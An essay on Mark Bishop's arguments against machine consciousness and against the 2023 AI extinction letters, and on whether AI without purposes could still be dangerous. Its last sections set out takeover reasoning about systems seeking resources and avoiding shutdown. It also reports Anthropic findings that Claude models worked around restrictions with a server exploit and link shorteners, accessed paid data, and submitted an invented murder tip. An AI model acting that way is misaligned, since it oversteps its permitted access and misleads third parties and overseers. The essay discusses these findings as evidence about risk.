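Bishop has presented these arguments at nearly every major British university, and he says the discussion becomes heated nine times out of ten. He told Pondering AI he thinks this happens because most of the AI researchers he has met are firm atheists and assume that anyone who denies that computers could be conscious must believe in something supernatural. He blames this assumption on narrow reading. AI is hard enough to take up all of a researcher's time, he says, so many still hold a view of the mind that was popular in the 1960s.

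This view is called functionalism. Putnam developed it, and Bishop explains it with mousetraps. One trap kills the mouse with a spring and another catches it unharmed, but both are mousetraps because of what they do. If minds are also defined by what they do, a mind could be made of silicon. Putnam later rejected the computational version of his theory, and the argument about rocks that Bishop borrowed was part of Putnam's case against it.

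Functionalism also encourages the hope that people could live for ever by copying a description of their brains onto a supercomputer. Bishop calls such ideas "death denial fantasies" and thinks they are as bizarre as the religious beliefs their supporters attack. He also thinks they are a form of dualism, because they treat the mind as something that can leave the body.

A functionalist doesn't have to accept that last point. A song can move from vinyl to a hard disk without having a soul, and it always needs some physical medium. The wish to live for ever may explain why some people like functionalism, but it doesn't affect whether functionalism is true. Narrow reading also doesn't explain the views of Chalmers, a philosopher who has spent much of his career on consciousness.

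Bishop answers the charge of mysticism well by pointing out that scientists now have theories of the mind that don't treat it as a computer. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch developed an embodied theory, in which thinking involves the whole body. Ecological theories build on James Gibson's work on how animals see. Enactive theories treat brain states as ways of interacting with the world, and embedded theories add the surrounding culture. Bishop also cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who realised that a robot can act intelligently without an internal representation of the world.

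The panel discussed language in a similar way. The summary in Made by Many contrasts the fixed texts that language models process with "languaging", an activity that depends on people's bodies, histories and circumstances. Its example is the song "Hurt", whose words have a very different emotional effect when Johnny Cash sings them than when Trent Reznor does.

These theories show that someone can deny that computation produces feeling without believing in anything supernatural, but they don't show that computation cannot produce feeling. Brooks's robots had onboard computer processors, so a machine can both have a body and run a program. Bishop also doesn't explain why a body's interactions with the world should feel like anything, though he thinks functionalists cannot answer the same question about programs.

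### How certain anyone should be

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, agrees with much of this. He argues that consciousness depends on being alive and that computation is probably not enough for it. Standard computation depends on the order of steps, not their exact timing, but brains have continuous electric fields, fine differences in timing, and chemicals that spread freely between cells. If consciousness depends on such things, a program that reproduced only the brain's computations would not produce consciousness.

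Seth also tries to explain why people believe that chatbots are conscious. We think of language as distinctively human and know that we are conscious, so when a machine uses language well, we tend to assume that it is conscious too. He prefers "confabulate" to "hallucinate" because "hallucinate" suggests that chatbots have experiences. Like Bishop, he thinks a wish to escape death is part of the appeal of uploading. The June panel discussed the same tendency to see minds everywhere, as when people take two dots and a line for a face. According to the summary, people can be overconfident both in assuming that machines are conscious and in dismissing them as mere numbers.

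Unlike Bishop, Seth does not claim to have a proof. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but would become more plausible if engineers built systems more like brains or living things. He acknowledges that functionalism is still widely accepted, which makes it hard to dismiss as a leftover from the 1960s.

In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) thinks that nobody knows whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and that we will have built huge numbers of systems whose consciousness is disputed before anyone finds out. He lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, including unity and some awareness of one's own experience, and argues that we can't find out which of them are essential by introspection or by analyzing the concept. If he is right, the panel's point that chatbots lack a unified self doesn't settle whether they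 feel.

Schwitzgebel also argues that conscious AI cannot be *obviously* impossible when so many experts take it seriously. In 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected it within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. These figures are not evidence that any machine feels, and Bishop could reply that the researchers are simply functionalists. But his certainty rests on an argument that specialists have disputed for more than twenty years, and their dispute gives little reason to be certain either way.

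## Bishop on hype, extinction warnings and the dangers he takes seriously

Bishop thought chatbots have no purposes, so he was impatient with people who warned in 2023 that AI might wipe out humanity. When he returned to Pondering AI late that year, he complained about two open letters, one published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, and the other in May by the Center for AI Safety, also a non-profit. He thought both relied on belief in the singularity, the supposed point after which AI improves itself until it outperforms humans at everything. The belief seemed to him "a cult". He added that many early signatories had "huge investments" in AI. Publishing the letters was "almost like stock market manipulation", he said, because they made the public think the systems were better than they were.

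### Who signed the letters

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked whether we should build minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it also asked about lost jobs and machines spreading untruth. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not mention the singularity or explain how AI might kill everyone.

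Bishop cited Sam Altman and Elon Musk as examples of early signatories, without distinguishing between the two letters. Musk signed the March letter. GBH's *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023) also lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus among the signatories. Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed the May statement, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Musk isn't among the first fifty names on the May statement's published list, though two co-founders of his company xAI are.

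Twenty of those fifty people listed a position at a company that builds large AI models, so Bishop was right that many signatories had a stake. Most of the others were academics, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe. The list also includes Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations. Some of them may own shares in AI companies, but they had no obvious reason to talk up the technology.

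Staff at the Future of Life Institute, not Musk, drafted the March letter, with advice from Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. However, Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

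### What a motive can show

A financial motive is a good reason not to take someone's word for something. This matters a great deal for the May statement, because its signatories gave no argument and relied on their standing. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, complained in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that they had not described a single path to extinction. But a reader who ignores every signatory with a job at an AI company still has to explain why Bengio and Robock signed. They may be mistaken, but they don't have that financial motive, so a reader needs some other reason to think they are.

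It is also unclear whether the motive works as Bishop supposes. Investors might take a warning of extinction as a sign that AI is powerful, or that governments are about to restrict it. Martyn Thomas, an emeritus professor of IT at Gresham College, told the Science Media Centre to watch for companies that wanted regulation to hold back competitors. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute thought the companies were distracting people from their own decisions. Bishop, Thomas and Aitken suggest three different motives, and nobody offered evidence of what the signatories had in mind. Meta was also investing heavily in AI and would have gained as much from hype, but its leaders did not sign, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) points out.

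The March letter fits Bishop's account less well, because a pause would have hurt OpenAI more than almost anyone. Musk might have gained from it, since he could have used the time to catch up. The BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* mentions that he had launched his own AI business by the summer. The institute replied to such worries that six months was too short for anyone to catch up.

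Bishop also mentioned a third letter, from the British Computer Society, the professional body for IT, which now calls itself BCS. More than 1,370 people signed its declaration that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity" and would do good if people made the right decisions about it. They included Luciano Floridi, whose paper on agency Bishop had discussed earlier that year. BCS's *The future of AI* lists only some of the signatories, and Bishop is not among those named. The letter called for professional standards and a code of conduct, and BCS's chief executive wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to build AI. BCS represents such professionals, so it would gain from that too. If that interest doesn't make its letter false, the same reasoning applies to Altman's and Musk's letters.

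The word "cult" has the same weakness, since people can believe something true with religious fervour. The institute's published reasoning was more modest than the word suggests. Its staff wrote that they knew of no natural barrier to machines matching the best humans at almost any task, but that they might be wrong. Bishop thinks there is a barrier, so what matters is whether his arguments establish one.

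### The harms on his own list

The letters particularly annoyed Bishop because he thought there were real things to worry about. In late 2023 he named privacy, bias, copyright and election manipulation, and said he wanted more research on them. He said an AI takeover was "fairly far down my list if it ever enters it at all".

Bishop was undecided about copyright. George R. R. Martin, John Grisham and other novelists had begun to sue companies such as OpenAI for training models on their books, and Microsoft had promised to pay the legal costs of customers who faced copyright claims over its AI tools. Bishop sympathised with the novelists, but wondered whether they would object to a human who read their novels and became an expert on them. The comparison is odd coming from him, because he denies that a model understands any of the text it is trained on. If a model doesn't read as a person does,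 a reader's freedom to learn from a book gives us little reason to think a company may train a model on it. Nevala added that a machine works on a very different scale.

In his Pondering AI interview early that year, Bishop was most alarmed about search engines. He had heard that Google considered ChatGPT an emergency, and at first he assumed that the company feared a rival, but then he thought of another reason. Google ranks a page more highly when many reputable pages link to it. With a language model, someone could cheaply generate thousands of believable pages claiming that vaccines are a hoax, link them together and push them up the results. Bishop thought governments were the most likely culprits because of the expense. He feared that the internet would fill up "like a big open sewer" and that within a year or two he might be unable to use Google for his work. In the letter he later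 attacked, the Future of Life Institute expressed much the same fear when it asked about machines spreading untruth.

He also worried about the people who label offensive text so that engineers can train models to avoid it. He believed that many were in Kenya, earning about two pounds an hour, and he thought the material was dangerous to them, despite the companies' claims about lifting them out of poverty. He expected AI to make rich people richer and leave poor people poor. None of these harms, including biased hiring decisions, depends on whether a model understands anything.

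Bishop was still excited about some uses of language models. A good summary could help a researcher decide which papers deserve several hours of careful reading, and his colleagues were already using Copilot to write basic code. He was most enthusiastic about translation. His friend Tim, who runs the Machine Learning Street Talk channel, had started a company that used language models to show live speech as text on glasses. Bishop's in-laws are Greek and profoundly deaf, and he hoped that glasses that turned his English into written Greek would transform his relationship with them.

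### AI-written text and radiologists

Much of the AI-written text that Bishop expected has appeared. The marketing firm Graphite ran 55,400 English-language articles and lists from a public web archive through programs that detect AI writing. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), 35.9 per cent of new articles were mainly AI-written within a year of ChatGPT's release, and 48 per cent within two years. The share has stayed at around half since early 2025. The Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI?* puts the share at about a tenth in mid-2026 for web pages of every kind, old and new. Pew found signs of AI writing in 35 per cent of pages published since ChatGPT's release, according to ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing*.

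Search engines have held up better than he feared. eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* describes another Graphite study, in which people had written 86 per cent of the pages that ranked highest on Google. But these studies measured who wrote the text, which doesn't show whether it was true. A government could also flood the results on one subject, such as a new vaccine, without noticeably changing the average for the whole web.

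Bishop's favourite example of failed hype is a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later the first signatory of the May statement. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Bishop misdated the forecast to about 2019 and said it concerned radiographers, who take the scans.

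The ten years have now passed, and the advice was bad. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* that the average American radiologist's salary was $571,000 in 2025 and that demand is growing fast. The US government expects radiology jobs to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all jobs, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

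The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his recommendation. Software could become better at reading scans while hospitals went on hiring radiologists, because the population is ageing, doctors order more scans, and radiologists do more than read them. So we can't judge the software from the job figures. Bishop's point that a model trained in one hospital often did badly in another is more relevant. The episode is a reason to be sceptical of Hinton's dates, but it has little bearing on whether AI could one day be dangerous.

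### Artificial stupidity

Bishop himself called AI an existential threat nine years before he complained about an "unwarranted climate of doom". In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told an interviewer that AI might redesign itself ever faster and supersede humans, who evolve slowly. Bishop replied that month in New Scientist with *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, and later at greater length in the essay *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He thought Hawking was wrong about the singularity because computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight, the three reasons he has always given. But he agreed that AI might threaten "mankind's future existence", because machines could do that without being cleverer than us.

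The danger Bishop had in mind was weapons that fire without a human decision. He belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts concerned about such weapons. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, to keep force in proportion, and to judge whether it is necessary. Bishop doubted that any foreseeable machine could do this reliably. He quoted a case from Human Rights Watch in which a frightened mother runs after her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would probably understand what was happening, but a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

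A mistake like that could kill a family, but it wouldn't endanger humanity. For the larger threat Bishop relied on escalation between machines. In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon were using programs that set the price of a book about flies by looking at each other's price, and the book reached $23,698,655.93. It is easy to see how this can happen. Suppose the first program charges $a$ times its rival's latest price and the second charges $b$ times the first's. After $n$ rounds, a starting price of $P_0$ has become

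$$P_n=P_0\,(ab)^n.$$

If $a=0.99$ and $b=1.25$, each round raises the price by almost 24 per cent, and a $50 book passes $23 million in 62 rounds. Each rule is sensible by itself, and neither seller wanted the result.

An armed robot can do harm before anyone notices an error. Bishop's example was the border between the two Koreas, where the South had installed robots armed with machine guns in 2010. People in a command centre operated them, but he imagined the North responding with its own robots and a small incursion growing into a nuclear confrontation. He did not explain how that would end humanity rather than kill a large number of people. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the computer scientist Alan Bundy (2016) agreed that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb, but thought they threatened individuals and not the species. Bundy later signed the BCS letter,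 which Bishop could not have signed without giving up what he wrote in 2014.

Bishop has consistently denied that machines will outgrow us and seize power, which is compatible with fearing an accidental war between stupid machines. But people who signed the May statement could have had that danger in mind too. Oscar Mendez Maldonado, a lecturer in robotics at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that he took the document to be mostly about people misusing AI. Bishop himself had a reason to agree with such a statement in 2014, so his later complaint applies to believers in the singularity and not to everyone who signed. In a short interview in late 2023, he no longer listed weapons among his worries, though he may simply not have thought of them.

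### Whether danger requires purposes

Bishop makes his best case against a takeover in the Hawking essay. He argues that a machine that doesn't understand or feel anything cannot form its own goals, and that any goal it seems to have reflects "a deep rooted longing in its designer". So it would have no reason to subjugate people unless an engineer had programmed it to, in which case the engineer is the danger. Tony Cohn, a professor of automated reasoning at the University of Leeds, made a similar but more cautious argument in 2023. He said that humans setting the goals was "a strong safeguard", but that someone could still give a machine a dangerous goal by accident.

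People who fear a takeover are mostly thinking of such accidents. An engineer gives a system an objective, and the system searches for whatever achieves it. Many objectives are easier to achieve with more money, computers and access, and nearly all are easier if nobody switches the system off. A system good enough at finding means to an end would therefore tend to find these means, whatever its objective, unless its training or surroundings prevented it. The argument doesn't require the machine to want anything or to know what it is doing.

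Bishop's walking robot helps to show why. It walked because its fitness function rewarded walking. If the student had instead rewarded the distance travelled by a sensor on one leg, the robot might just as inevitably have ended up lying on its back and waving that leg. Its lack of purposes would not have prevented this, because the algorithm used the fitness function the student wrote, even if it did not match what he wanted.

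The Chinese room doesn't help Bishop here either. To show that AI is safe, he needs a limit on what it can do, and the thought experiment doesn't establish one. If rules can produce perfect conversation without understanding, as Searle supposes, the thought experiment gives no reason why they couldn't also produce an excellent plan for breaking into a bank's computers.

In the Hawking essay, Bishop claims that there will always be a "humanity gap", so that a person working with an AI system will be more powerful than the same system alone. If that is true, people should be able to keep control with the help of their own AI. But of the three arguments Bishop relies on, only Penrose's concerns what machines can do, and the truths Penrose thinks a machine would miss are of little use in a struggle for power. Even if people working with AI are more powerful, they can still lose if they notice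 the problem too late.

This reply to Bishop shows that a machine without purposes could be dangerous, but not how likely that is. The likelihood depends on whether engineers can train systems that reliably stop at a restriction, and whether the systems become capable enough for their mistakes to be catastrophic, both of which are empirical questions.

### What Claude did on real websites

Some evidence comes from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Its Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, sent a sensitive form through a real website, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic called most of this "persistence",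 meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic said it had told the model not to log in, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached a detective.

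Bishop could fairly call the false tip artificial stupidity, because a person who grasped what a murder inquiry is would not invent a witness as an exercise. The cases of persistence fit the other side's argument better, because the model competently found a way past an obstacle to finish the job. In both kinds of case, people can decide that Claude did something wrong without settling whether it understood the task. Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction in an April 2026 risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals", but had seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks.

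All this is a very long way from extinction. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the world and were much less severe than security incidents it had reported in July and September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, with some safeguards deliberately switched off. This is the worst of the company's recent disclosures. To threaten humanity, a system would have to do lasting damage on an enormous scale while people tried to stop it. In October, Anthropic was able to turn off live internet access for its internal evaluations. But people can only stop what they have noticed, and the Philadelphia police did not hear about the tip until Anthropic told them, more than eleven weeks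 after Claude sent it.
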